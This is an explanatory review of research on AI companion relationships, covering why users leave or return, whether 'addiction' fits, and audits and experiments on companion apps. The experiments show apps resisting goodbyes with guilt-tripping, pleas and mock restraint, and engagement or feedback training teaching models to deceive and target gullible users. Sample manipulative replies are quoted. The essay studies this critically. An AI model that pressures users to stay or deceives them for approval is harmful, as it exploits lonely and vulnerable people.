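### What happened after the relationships ended

The team's other paper, *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, follows the same 16 people through the whole course of their relationships. The tables in the two papers match row by row, including the people's ages, the apps they used, and how long their relationships lasted and how they turned out. The papers therefore can't corroborate each other, and citing them as separate studies counts the same people twice.

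The two papers leave very different impressions. In the September preprint, a woman who had decided to delete Replika after an exam recalls a farewell conversation that made her second-guess everything. In the *Arc* paper, she calls the same relationship "a trial run". She said the companion's pep talks had given her confidence, and she made many good friends when she started college. Even the woman who received the suicide threat thought she had gained a better idea of how to talk to a man and what to avoid in one. The November coverage drew on the preprint, the gloomier of the two papers.

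The more positive paper needs some caution too. Its abstract states that the relationships improved participants' wellbeing and reduced symptoms of mental health disorders, but its limitations section explains that these are participants' own impressions, not measured effects. One of the successes is the Brazilian man, who stopped taking his anxiety medication and gave up therapy because he felt so much better with his companion's help. He may have been right to, but the paper's only evidence is his own account.

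Chen and Hiniker divide the relationships into four stages: forming, deepening, dissolving and what comes afterwards. People started them because they were lonely, stressed about exams or curious about a fantasy, or because they had seen someone do it on social media. The relationships deepened because the companion was always available and required little effort. Four of the 16 participants either wondered whether they might one day share a reality with their companion, in this life or the next, or firmly believed they would. One man imagined waking up in her arms after he died. The researchers call for urgent work on such beliefs, and mention an American teenager who took his own life in 2024 believing that he would then be with his AI companion. We can't tell from a sample like this how common the belief is, but four cases are a good reason to study it further.

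Most of the reasons for stopping were ordinary. Updates and memory failures broke some relationships, but in other cases people's circumstances changed. An 18-year-old who had relied on his companion during exams found he did not need her once they were over. A 24-year-old decided his was keeping him from his schoolwork. The Replika user missed doing things together. She could describe a film to her companion and get an intelligent reply, but the companion had never seen it. She first turned the romance into a friendship and later ended it.

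The paper counts seven breakups and five returns, but the share of people who returned is unclear. Those counts suggest that only two people stayed away, yet the table lists six relationships as ended. Either some of those who returned later left again, or the researchers did not count every ending as a breakup. They may not have counted a relationship that simply faded after exams, for example. Depending on how many of the five who returned are also among the six whose relationships ended, between seven and eleven people stopped at some point, so the share who returned is between five in eleven and five in seven. The table lists the relationships of all three returners quoted in the paper as ongoing, which fits the lower share a little better.

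Their explanations for going back are more informative than the numbers. The Maoxiang student had stopped talking to her companion because she wasn't sure whether he liked her or was only programmed to seem as if he did. Within days, she had nobody to share funny things and good food with. "It feels like taking drugs," she said of trying to live without him. A 20-year-old left Kindroid out of shame because many of his friends were artists who strongly opposed AI. He was lonely without it, went back, and now lies to his friends about it. A third participant returned after about a year, "because I was lonely, I guess", and thought he would need his companions less if he had a partner or a busier social life.

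None of the three said that a companion had talked them into returning. They mostly attributed their return to things that had been missing from their lives before they first opened the app, though the Kindroid user also cited the lifelike avatars, which are a design choice. The Replika user was the only participant who described wavering because of a farewell conversation, and she deleted the app anyway. A plea might still work on someone who would never mention it in an interview, since people do not always know why they do things.

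People who went back did not always resume the romance. The 21-year-old with the jealous Character.AI companion once hoped they would be together forever. She now thinks of him as "a free therapy option", feels guilty about how attached she still is, and is trying to break away.

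## Forum posts: why people who want to leave find it hard

The participants who told Chen and Hiniker why they had gone back to an AI partner mostly said they had been lonely without one. Many Reddit users have written about the same difficulty, often while trying to quit and without any researcher asking them. Their posts give researchers far more cases than interviews can, but much less information about each person. Several teams have used such posts to argue that people can become addicted to chatbots, but other psychologists doubt that the evidence supports this conclusion.

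### Leaving and going back

The most direct research on leaving is a September 2026 preprint by Qing Xiao, Hong Shen and colleagues, led from Carnegie Mellon University. They analysed 2,782 Reddit posts about cutting down on or quitting AI companions, and interviewed 16 people who had struggled to leave. They describe a cycle they call "addictive intimacy", in which the qualities that make an AI relationship appealing also make it hard to leave.

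Other research suggests how such a cycle might work. People in the Washington study told Chen and Hiniker they were relieved to have somewhere to take their feelings without burdening friends or family. One participant's friends were busy and mostly lived in other cities, whereas the companion replied at any hour. Over time, a user might come to rely on the companion whenever they have a bad evening. If they then delete the app because it is taking up too much of their life, they lose their usual way of coping just as quitting makes bad evenings more likely, and they can reinstall the app in a minute or two.

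Some teenagers say they find it hard to quit chatbots. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) covers 318 posts from the Character.AI community on Reddit by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. "I try to quit, but I feel empty," one of them wrote. Others struggled to find anything that felt similar. According to The Brighter Side's *Rising dependence on AI chatbots sparks concern among teens*, a news summary of the research, 4.7% of the posts described deleting the app, reinstalling it and repeating the cycle when the writer felt lonely, low or stressed. Those roughly 15 posts show that the cycle happens, but they are too few to work out who gets caught in it.

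Unlike most people who delete a mobile game, someone leaving a chatbot may feel that they are letting someone down. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, sorted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers into 53 topics. They found that people could feel guilt, obligation, grief or distress even when they knew the companion was artificial. Martin's experience with Quinn was therefore not unique to him. Posts like these can't show whether knowing that a companion is artificial makes such feelings weaker.

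The company can also add to the guilt. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the message that Character.AI showed in 2025 to people who were deleting their accounts. It warned that they would lose everything, including "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together". The company almost certainly wrote this fixed message itself, whereas a language model generates a persona's pleas during a chat. The message is therefore better evidence of a company's intentions than the chat excerpts in the Washington study. People need a warning that their chats will be permanently deleted, but it doesn't have to mention love. Nobody has published figures on how many users decided to keep their accounts after reading the message.

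### What people are hooked on, and what helps

People can struggle to quit a chatbot without being in love with it, and Shen and colleagues looked for different kinds of struggle. They found 14 usable subreddits through Google searches for words such as "AI", "chatbot" and "addiction". In each one, software ranked the posts by how close they were in meaning to a query such as "addiction", and the lead researcher checked the top 100 by hand. The team also collected popular comments. Their analysis covers 334 posts and comments written between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the end of April 2025, so it doesn't cover experiences with the current models.

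The researchers describe three types of chatbot addiction. In "escapist roleplay", people become absorbed in stories. In "pseudosocial companion", they treat the chatbot as a friend or partner. In "epistemic rabbit hole", they can't stop asking questions. In all three types, users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort, which the researchers call the "AI genie" phenomenon. Multiple cases involved sexual content.

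Only the second type can end in an AI breakup as such, but people can move from one type to another, as Martin did with Quinn.

Posters disagreed about what had helped them quit, and the disagreement partly followed these types. Shen and colleagues suggest that substitution, replacing the chatbot with another activity, may work better for people who use it for escapist role-play. This makes sense, because a novel, a game or a writing group can also supply a story. Substitution is harder for someone who misses one particular persona, because the obvious substitutes are a human partner, who may not be available, and another persona, which Veenstra found after Steve.

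Deleting the app doesn't seem to be enough for people who used it because they were lonely. By contrast, the Washington participant who stopped once his exams were over needed no strategy. Shen and colleagues list therapy, medication, monitoring and peer support as approaches that have worked for other behavioural addictions. Reddit already offers a rough form of peer support, where teenagers who write about overusing Character.AI mostly get advice and sympathy, though some replies are dismissive or mocking.

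These posts are weak evidence about which strategies work. Posters were judging their own attempts, sometimes within days of starting, and the researchers couldn't check on them a few months later. A proper test would assign people who want to quit to different strategies and see who was still away after, say, six months.

### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Karen Shen, the paper's first author and a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia (UBC), has no such doubts about the word. In UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), she describes the paper as the first to make "a strong case for AI addiction". The case rests largely on six signs of behavioural addiction that the psychologist Mark Griffiths set out:

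- Salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts.
- Mood regulation: they use it to change how they feel.
- Tolerance: they need more and more of it for the same effect.
- Withdrawal: they feel bad when they stop or cut down.
- Conflict: it interferes with the rest of their life.
- Relapse: they try to cut down and fail.

Shen and colleagues report that the symptoms in the posts they studied mirror these signs. This is partly because they chose their subreddits and search terms by looking for posts that already fitted Griffiths's definition. The posts are still good evidence that some people experience their chatbot use this way, often with real harm, but they don't reliably show that the six signs describe heavy chatbot users in general.

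The signs can be hard to apply to a single story. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), another study based on Reddit, summarizes representative posts, including one about a user who had relied on the same companion for emotional support for more than a year, during a period of isolation and stress. After they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages, an update made the companion's replies cooler and more distant. The user felt rejected and manipulated, and grieved despite knowing that the companion was not human. They stopped using it and described this as losing a "virtual companion".

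Mood regulation clearly fits. Salience probably does too, because tens of thousands of messages in a little over a year works out at dozens a day. Tolerance is unsupported, because the user doesn't mention needing more and more. Conflict is uncertain, since the user was isolated but may have been isolated already. Withdrawal does not fit, because the distress began while the user could still chat as much as they liked, and it began because the companion had changed. The user left and had not relapsed by the time of the post.

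So a case that the researchers chose to illustrate emotional dependency clearly shows one of the six signs and probably shows another. The user behaved much more like someone whose partner had turned cold. A compulsive gambler whose casino became unfriendly would usually look for another one. However, the researchers put the case under a broad heading, "Self-Regulation Difficulties", which also covers dependency and recovery, and they warn against reading the summaries as clinical reports. They also paraphrased the posts to protect people's privacy, which may have removed some relevant details.

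The word describes other posters much better. One teenager in the Character.AI research reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, or nearly 13 hours a day. People who keep reinstalling an app they want to quit, and whose schoolwork is suffering, have at least two of the more serious signs.

Several of these signs also describe ordinary love, so some are more serious than others. People in love think about their partner constantly, turn to them for comfort and feel terrible when they are apart. The psychologist Liam Satchell and colleagues made a similar point about social media in a satirical 2020 study. They reworded questions from well-known social media addiction scales to ask about spending time with friends in person. By the usual scoring methods, 69% of their sample counted as addicted to their friends.

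Questionnaires about AI companions have the same weakness. One in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) asks people whether they could see themselves becoming "restless or troubled" if someone prohibited them from using their companion. Most happily married people would presumably say yes about their spouse. Respondents also have to predict their own reaction, which people aren't very good at. In 2008 Paul Eastwick and colleagues found that people in human relationships expected a breakup to upset them more than it did.

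The definition of gaming disorder in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, avoids part of this problem. It requires impaired control over gaming, a growing priority for gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continued gaming despite harm, typically for 12 months. It does not require withdrawal or tolerance, though both are among the criteria for internet gaming disorder in the American manual, DSM-5. Neither manual has an entry for chatbots. By the ICD-11 standard, the user who left after the update would have no disorder, because they stopped when the relationship became bad for them. The teenager with 89 hours of screen time might have one, but one week of screen time isn't enough to tell.

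*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical narrative review, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that these bonds can be personally meaningful, but conclude that the studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They also conclude that people's involvement varies widely.

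"Attachment" has a stricter meaning here than fondness. In John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth's theory, an attachment figure is someone a person tries to stay close to, misses when separated and turns to when frightened. The figure is also a secure base, someone whose support makes it easier to explore the world. Forum users often write about missing their chatbots and seeking comfort from them, but much less about using them as a secure base. The Replika user in the Washington study, who said her companion's pep talks had helped her make friends at college, comes fairly close, though only by her own account.

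The review is a useful correction to the more confident claims, but it has limits. It covers only 12 studies, and because it is a narrative review, the reviewers weighed them by judgement instead of combining them statistically. Evidence that falls short of showing a disorder also doesn't rule one out. The research is young, and most of it, including all the Reddit studies, could not have established a disorder even if there is one. That would take clinical interviews over months.

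A person can be unable to stop doing something they want to stop without meeting the criteria for any disorder. If "addictive intimacy" means only this, the review gives no reason to reject the term. But the dispute does affect what to advise. Grieving people often benefit from a chance to say goodbye, so a final conversation with the companion might help them. For someone who uses the app compulsively, that conversation may be just another session, and in the Washington study a farewell conversation made the Replika user waver. The same person can be both grieving and using the app compulsively, which may be why neither "addiction" nor "grief" fully describes many of these posts.

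### Who posts, and who doesn't

People who leave without any trouble have little reason to post about it, so forum posts can greatly overstate how often quitting is hard. Suppose that 1,000 people delete an AI companion and 100 of them find it hard. If 30 of those 100 write about it on Reddit, but only nine of the other 900 do, then 30 of the 39 posts (77%) will describe a struggle, even though only 10% of the people who quit had one. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. People who spend months trying to quit also have more time to post, which makes the problem worse.

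How researchers search for posts also affects how common addiction appears to be. Shen and colleagues looked for posts about addictive use, so every entry they analysed was about it. *Technically Love*, a 2026 paper by Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, started from posts in which people said they were in a romance with an AI. It puts 85 posts under addiction, overreliance and mental health harm, compared with 200 about positive intimate relationships and 181 about companions behaving in unwanted ways. *Me and My Bot* (2026), which discusses the same research, gives a total of more than 3,300 posts, so fewer than 3% fell under addiction and related harms. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) reports a figure of 9.5% for emotional dependency and addiction in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a subreddit for people with AI partners.

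These figures don't measure the share of users who are addicted. People in a forum for happy couples may keep quiet about their problems, and someone posting about a software bug can be in serious trouble. *Me and My Bot* adds that posts filtered for romance can't show how much of the discussion about companions concerns people's own relationships.

Chat logs avoid some of the limitations of forum posts. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They looked for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that is becoming compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the person's autonomy. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Visible harm to the user or their relationships appeared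 in 12 conversations (10.5%), so most conversations with signs of overreliance showed no visible harm.

These conversations also have gaps. Among the participants whose files had usable dates, half had chat histories covering about two and a half hours or less, which is very short for a relationship. Only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to share their chats, and they may have had less to hide than the rest. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 transcripts that were purely role-play, because a character's feelings in a story may not be the user's own. That was sensible, but it would probably also have removed the early part of a relationship like Martin's. And if someone lost a job or a marriage over a companion and never mentioned it in the chat, the researchers would not have seen it.

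Researchers often use a language model to read large collections of posts, which adds another source of error. *Frictionless Love* (2026) examined whether the role a companion plays in someone's life is associated with signs of addiction. The study had a language model read a Reddit post, pick out the sentence about the user and the companion, infer the companion's role, and predict which signs were present. The model was given definitions of the signs. For example, mood regulation meant using the companion to regulate emotions, such as by seeking comfort, and withdrawal meant reactions such as anxiety or irritability when the person cut down or stopped.

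The definitions are close to Griffiths's, and a model that applies them literally will make the mistake that Satchell and colleagues were satirising. Someone who writes that they talked to their companion after a bad day is seeking comfort, and someone who is anxious after a breakup meets the definition of withdrawal. The researchers' example of mood regulation came from someone who already called themselves "unhealthily addicted", which makes the label look more clear-cut than it will be for most posts.

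Human annotators checked the model's work. For the companion's role, they saw the model's answer and said whether it was correct, which tends to encourage agreement. For the signs of addiction, they selected all that applied from a list, which is a better test. The check started from the sentences the model had picked out, so it couldn't reveal any the model had missed.

Even a fairly accurate model can be unreliable at detecting something rare. Suppose 50 posts in 1,000 describe a relapse, which is close to the rate in the teenagers' posts. A model that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 45 real relapses and about 48 false ones, so more than half of the flagged posts will be mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues tested this kind of labelling against human annotators and found that models could detect 12 of their 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up.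 This is encouraging, but a researcher with a new collection of posts won't know in advance which set-up will work.

A comparison group would help with many of these problems. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared companion users on Reddit with matched users, interviewed 18 people, and found mixed effects from using a companion. Nobody has yet done an equivalent study of leaving one, which would mean following users from before they decide to quit.

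Members of the Carnegie Mellon team are trying other methods. Hong Shen describes attachment as "something that emerges over time", and Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that the researchers are reading court documents from cases of alleged harm to see how such relationships developed. Court cases can contain far more detail than a Reddit post, but they are even less representative, since hardly any relationships with chatbots end in a lawsuit. The team is also simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users. Enough of these could show how a chatbot responds when someone tries to leave, but not how a real person copes in the weeks afterwards.

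## Goodbye messages: how often chatbots resist, whether it works, and why they do it

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how companion chatbots react when someone wants to leave, though it studied goodbyes at the end of a chat rather than breakups. The researchers used simulated users to collect 1,200 replies to goodbyes from six companion apps, then ran three experiments to test whether replies that discourage leaving keep people chatting.

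### How often companion apps resist a goodbye

Most people leave a chatbot without saying goodbye. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that about 11% to 20% of users said an explicit goodbye, depending on the data set, though on some apps more than half did so after longer conversations. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School told the Gazette that a company can tell from a goodbye that the user is about to leave. A company that earns money from engagement will be tempted to delay them.

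In the audit, the team had GPT-4o play the user and exchange four rounds of messages with a companion. They then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but they were simulated goodbyes sent to real apps.

The researchers sorted the replies that resisted the goodbye into six tactics:

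- **Premature exit** suggests that the user is going too soon: "You're leaving already?"
- **Fear of missing out** hints at something worth staying for, such as a selfie the companion took today.
- **Emotional neglect** implies that leaving will hurt the companion: "Please don't leave, I need you!"
- **Emotional pressure to respond** puts the user on the spot with questions: "Why? Are you going somewhere?"
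- **Ignoring the goodbye** means carrying on with the conversation as if the user had not mentioned leaving.
- **Physical or coercive restraint** implies that the user needs permission to go. In one reply, the companion grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going."

At least one of these tactics appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. None appeared in the 200 replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellbeing.

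The widely quoted average of 37% manipulative replies excludes Flourish. Across all 1,200 goodbyes, the share was 31%. The researchers write in their general discussion that "nearly half" of replies were manipulative, which matches neither figure.

The 37% also covers very different replies. The most common tactic, premature exit, appeared in 34% of the manipulative replies and resembles what a friendly host might say to a departing guest. Emotional neglect, the closest match to the begging in the November headlines, appeared in 21%, and restraint in 13%. That is about eight pleas and five attempts at restraint per 100 goodbyes on the five apps, so a regular user could expect to see a plea eventually.

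Hiniker and colleagues count "just come back whenever you can, I'll be here" as coaxing, whereas the Harvard team would probably have classed it as an ordinary goodbye.

The differences between apps are hard to interpret. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the team chose at random from the popular characters on the screen. If PolyBuzz's popular characters are more possessive than Character.AI's, that could account for much of the gap. Replika's figure is easier to interpret because the team created a new companion for each conversation instead of choosing a public one. So an app can produce these replies even when no other user has written a jealous character.

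De Freitas and colleagues argue that the tactics must be part of the apps' default behaviour because they appeared after only four rounds of messages. That seems right, but an audit of such short chats can't show how a companion would reply if its saved notes included a year of affectionate messages.

A Replika spokesperson told Wired in 2025 that the company designed its companion to let users log off easily, and that the companion would even encourage them to take breaks. About seven in ten of the Replika replies in the audit were consistent with that description. Character.AI told Wired it had not reviewed the study.

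### Whether it works

In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. The software then told them to send a goodbye. Jessie replied with a message scripted for the group to which each participant had been randomly assigned. One group got a plain goodbye wishing them a calm and peaceful day. The other five groups each got a different tactic from the audit; the experiment did not test "ignoring the goodbye". Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

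The table shows how long they stayed and how many messages they sent after Jessie's answer, along with how common each tactic was in the audit. The last column comes from a later experiment in which different people rated how much they would want to stop using an app that replied like this.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Wish to quit the app (out of 100) |
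|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. News reports often say they increased engagement "up to 14 times". That figure is for the number of messages sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply, in which Jessie mentioned having one more thing to say before the user left. It is so large because people in the plain-goodbye group sent almost nothing. The strongest tactic added between three and four messages and less than a minute and a half to the chat, and the plea added 26 seconds.

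Those extra messages were also short. In the fear-of-missing-out group they averaged about five words, and a typical one was "Sure what is it?" Jessie wrote only in reply, so anyone who wanted to hear the one more thing had to send a message first, whereas a wish for a peaceful day needs no answer. Any reply that invites a response, even a harmless offer to summarise the chat, might therefore produce part of the effect. Adding a group that got such an offer would show how much of the effect comes from manipulation.

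After the chat, participants rated how angry, curious and guilty Jessie's answer had made them feel, and how much it had made them want to continue for fun. The team used mediation analysis, which checks whether a tactic raised an emotion and whether people who felt more of that emotion stayed longer. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out reply. For every tactic, anger was linked to more messages and more words but not to more time, which suggests that angry people replied quickly. Neither enjoyment nor guilt helped explain any of the effects.

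The evidence on emotions is weaker than the rest. Random assignment shows that the tactics caused the extra messages, but the emotions were not randomly assigned, and people rated them only after any further chatting.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which someone had answered one of the manipulative replies. Three-quarters of these people said again that they were leaving. About 43% were polite about it, 31% were curious and 15% reacted badly. One person who had already said they were leaving told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". Another, whom Jessie had supposedly grabbed by the arm, suggested talking again after eight that evening. Nass and Moon described people being polite to desktop computers in much the same way. Every one of these messages would count as a success in a company's engagement figures, even though most of the people who sent them were still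 trying to leave.

De Freitas and colleagues repeated the fear-of-missing-out test with 1,160 people chosen to represent the US population. Some chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes beforehand and others for five. The tactic worked again, and equally well in both groups, raising curiosity but not enjoyment. The team concludes that such tactics don't need a deep bond to work. That is fair for a tactic that relies on curiosity, but we can't tell from ten extra minutes with Jessie what months with a companion would do. The team accepts that a longer or more intimate relationship might strengthen the tactics that rely on guilt. Guilt might have a large effect on somebody like Martin, even though it had no measurable effect on paid participants who had only just met the chatbot.

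The participants also had little reason to leave. They were saying goodbye on the software's instructions, and the researchers were paying them for their time. Outside the study, a user might ignore the chatbot's "one more thing" when late for work, or stay for an hour when lonely at midnight.

### What it costs the company

In the final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange in which a user of a fictional app called Companiona said they were leaving and the companion replied. Compared with a neutral reply, replies that used restraint or emotional neglect made people much more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. Ratings of whether the company deserved to be sued were 17 out of 100 for the neutral reply, 37 for restraint and 31 for neglect. The fear-of-missing-out reply did not significantly worsen any of these measures.

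In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, a podcast from Tech Policy Press, De Freitas says that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation when it relies on fear of missing out. In his own data, however, participants rated a reply of this kind as more manipulative than a neutral one, though it didn't make them want to leave. Noticing manipulation may still offer some protection. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), the announcement of a talk by De Freitas, curiosity does less to keep people chatting when they perceive manipulative intent.

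Saying you would quit an imaginary app is easier than quitting a real one, but some participants also reacted outside the experiment. After the main experiment, one posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit, and other participants joined in. One described Jessie as "suddenly possessive and clingy". Another was reminded of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left her.

Emotional neglect was the least effective of the five tactics at keeping people in the chat and one of the two most likely to drive them away for good. A company designing a way to keep its users would be unwise to choose it, yet it was the second most common tactic in the audit.

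### Why a chatbot pleads

A chatbot may plead with a user to stay because of the role it is playing, the instructions it was given, or training that rewards longer chats. These causes can also combine.

#### The role

Like Quinn's pleas, a chatbot's reply to an everyday goodbye can come from fiction, where lovers run after trains or ask for five more minutes. In those cases, the chatbot writes "Don't go" simply because the line fits the scene.

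Some developers have deliberately made their models write more like fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early chatbot on the Chai app. The team gave it extra training on novels and other literature because they had found that ordinary conversations made it bland. The model is old and tiny by current standards, but it is easy to see why developers of an entertainment product would prefer drama to small talk.

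*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as companions in 1,300 settings. Each model received only the conversation so far and a character card with a name, description and personality. It had no instructions about keeping users on an app. Another model played the user and tried to draw out a particular kind of harm, such as manipulation or control. On average, the companions did something harmful in 9.8% of conversations with one reply and 28.1% of those with seven.

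So a model can behave badly in character even when no company has asked it to. But the rate varied widely among the ten models. In the seven-reply conversations, it was about 5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 58% for Qwen3-32B, although both worked from the same set of character cards. The behavior therefore depends on what a model's developers did to it beforehand as well as on the role it plays.

These percentages cover 13 kinds of harm, including hate speech and encouragement of self-harm, so they don't measure how often the models plead. The simulated users were also unusually determined. Longer conversations offer more chances to fail, so the increase with length does not by itself mean that the models got worse as they went on. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of failing, about half of the seven-reply conversations would contain a failure.

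#### Instructions

Someone may ask for a clingy persona, much as Ayrin asked for a possessive boyfriend. But instructions that don't mention goodbyes can also lead a chatbot to resist them. A company might reasonably tell a companion to be affectionate and show an interest in the user's plans. When the user then says they are going, the reply "Leaving already? Where to?" follows that instruction. The Harvard team would probably have counted it as manipulation, and the person who wrote the instruction might be surprised to see it.

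Products designed to need attention are much older than language models. Karpas compares AI companions to the Tamagotchi, the egg-shaped toy of 1996 whose digital creature died if its owner neglected it. The toy had almost no intelligence, but its designers made it need care, and children and adults became very attached to it.

#### Training that rewards engagement

A company can also make a chatbot plead without instructing it to, by rewarding something that pleading happens to increase. Many developers train a model by scoring its replies and making the higher-scoring kinds more likely. Suppose the score is the number of messages the user sends afterwards, and "please don't go" makes one user in five send five more messages while the other four leave at once. The plea then averages one extra message per user. If a plain goodbye gets none, training will favour the plea, even though it fails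 with 80% of users.

One real product, the 2023 Chai system, came close to this example. Irvine and colleagues trained a second program, called a reward model, to estimate the probability that a user would reply to a given message. The simplest version learned from past chats, where a chatbot message counted as engaging only if the user answered it. When a user wrote, the chatbot drafted several replies, four in one series of tests, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

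Under that rule, the last message before someone leaves always counts as a failure, however kind it was. "Sleep well!" scores zero if the user goes to sleep, while "Wait, one more thing" scores one if the user types "what?" The final message gets the same score whether the user left out of boredom or because it was late.

The method worked well by the company's own standards. In tests on the app, conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of users who kept coming back rose by more than 30%. Hiniker and colleagues point out that longer chats can also bring in money directly through adverts.

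Whether training for engagement favours pleading depends on what the company measures and over what period. Chai's researchers also tried treating a reply as bad if the user pressed the button for a different one. That rule would have marked the plea "Don't abandon me" as bad, because the interviewee who received it regenerated the reply.

Counting messages over a longer period can also reverse the result of the invented example. Suppose the plea annoys one user in 100 so much that they delete the app, and that they would otherwise have sent 200 more messages over the following month. The plea then loses an average of two messages per user and gains only one. A company that trained its chatbot on the whole month's count would end up with one that said goodnight instead of pleading.

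Chai's case is a reason to be careful about blaming engagement training. Of the six companies, only Chai has a published account of training on whether users reply, yet two years later its app resisted goodbyes least often among the five that did so at all. The company may well have changed its models and methods in between.

Other developers have considered training on users' approval, such as the thumbs-up button, instead of the time they spend chatting. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small Llama model that had already had safety training and trained it further on simulated users' ratings. Within a few rounds, it was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, and encouraging those who wanted to take drugs to do so.

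In one version, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, and their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the rest sensible advice. Mixing in more safety training and filtering out bad conversations helped only in some cases and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

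None of those scenarios involved a goodbye, and the researchers designed them to reward manipulation. The work is two years old and used a weak model. It shows that this kind of training can create manipulation, not that any companion company has done so. But the result suggests that the Harvard audit, which used 200 polite goodbyes from GPT-4o, could have missed a companion that had learned to plead only with people who seemed likely to give in.

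#### Assistants that nobody designed as companions

General assistants also tend to prolong emotional conversations. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 368 test messages like those people write to companion chatbots. In one, the user thanks the chatbot for being the only one who truly understands them. The researchers sent the messages to four general-purpose models, and a fifth model judged the answers.

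Gemma-3, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 all encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Gemma-3 did so most and Phi-4 least. Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when the conversation turned to love or friendship. But it set few boundaries when users described loneliness or mental health problems, even though boundaries arguably matter more then.

One behaviour the judge looked for was "retention", which means keeping a conversation going beyond what the user needs, often with follow-up questions. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that such behaviours emerge naturally from the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. That would explain why people see them in products with no romantic purpose. But the team tested only finished models, so they could not observe which part of training was responsible.

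INTIMA is of limited use for understanding goodbyes because none of its 31 message types is a goodbye, and each test consists of one message and one reply. A follow-up question can also just be polite. The four models are now well out of date, though researchers still use the benchmark's categories. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), a study of how people open up to chatbots, used three judges instead of one and found that all three disagreed with one another in only about 1.6% of cases. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but this doesn't settle whether caring and clingy questions belong under the same label.

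### How to tell the causes apart

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from training, developers' instructions or some side effect, and whether the designers know how common they are. More chats alone would not be enough to find out. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversations and estimated how each chatbot tends to respond to users who are lonely, grieving or in a crisis. GPT-4.1 mostly gave advice, Character.AI's responses varied, and Replika consistently asked questions and stayed present. Replika's questions could come from training that rewards replies, an instruction to be a good listener, or the role of a caring friend, and the conversations would look the same in each case.

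Researchers could measure how much the role matters by comparing a possessive persona with a milder one on the same model, for goodbyes as well as for the suicide threat. To test the effect of the company's instructions, they could run the same model and character card with and without them. To test the effect of training, they would need copies of the model from before and after the company trained it on engagement. If only the later copy produces pleas to stay, with the same card and instructions, the training caused them.

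Anyone can run the first of these tests on a freely available model. The other two mostly need the company's help or a court order, because companies rarely publish the instructions they give their chatbots and hardly ever release earlier copies of a model.

The Harvard figures offer indirect evidence on why chatbots resist goodbyes: the manipulative replies look more like a model playing a clingy character than the result of careful optimisation. Apps that had learned their replies by trying to keep people after a goodbye would probably use the most effective tactic most often. Fear of missing out kept people more than twice as long as a plea and did not make them want to quit, so it should suit a company in both the short and long term. But it appeared in only 16% of the manipulative replies, and the two most common tactics, premature exit and emotional neglect, were the two least effective.

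This clue is weak, because pleas may work much better on people who love their companion than on strangers in a 15-minute experiment, and because crude training often produces a tactic that works fairly well even when a better one exists. But if the clue is right, companies that train harder on engagement may end up with chatbots that make fewer desperate pleas and offer more selfies, and their users would probably complain less and stay longer.

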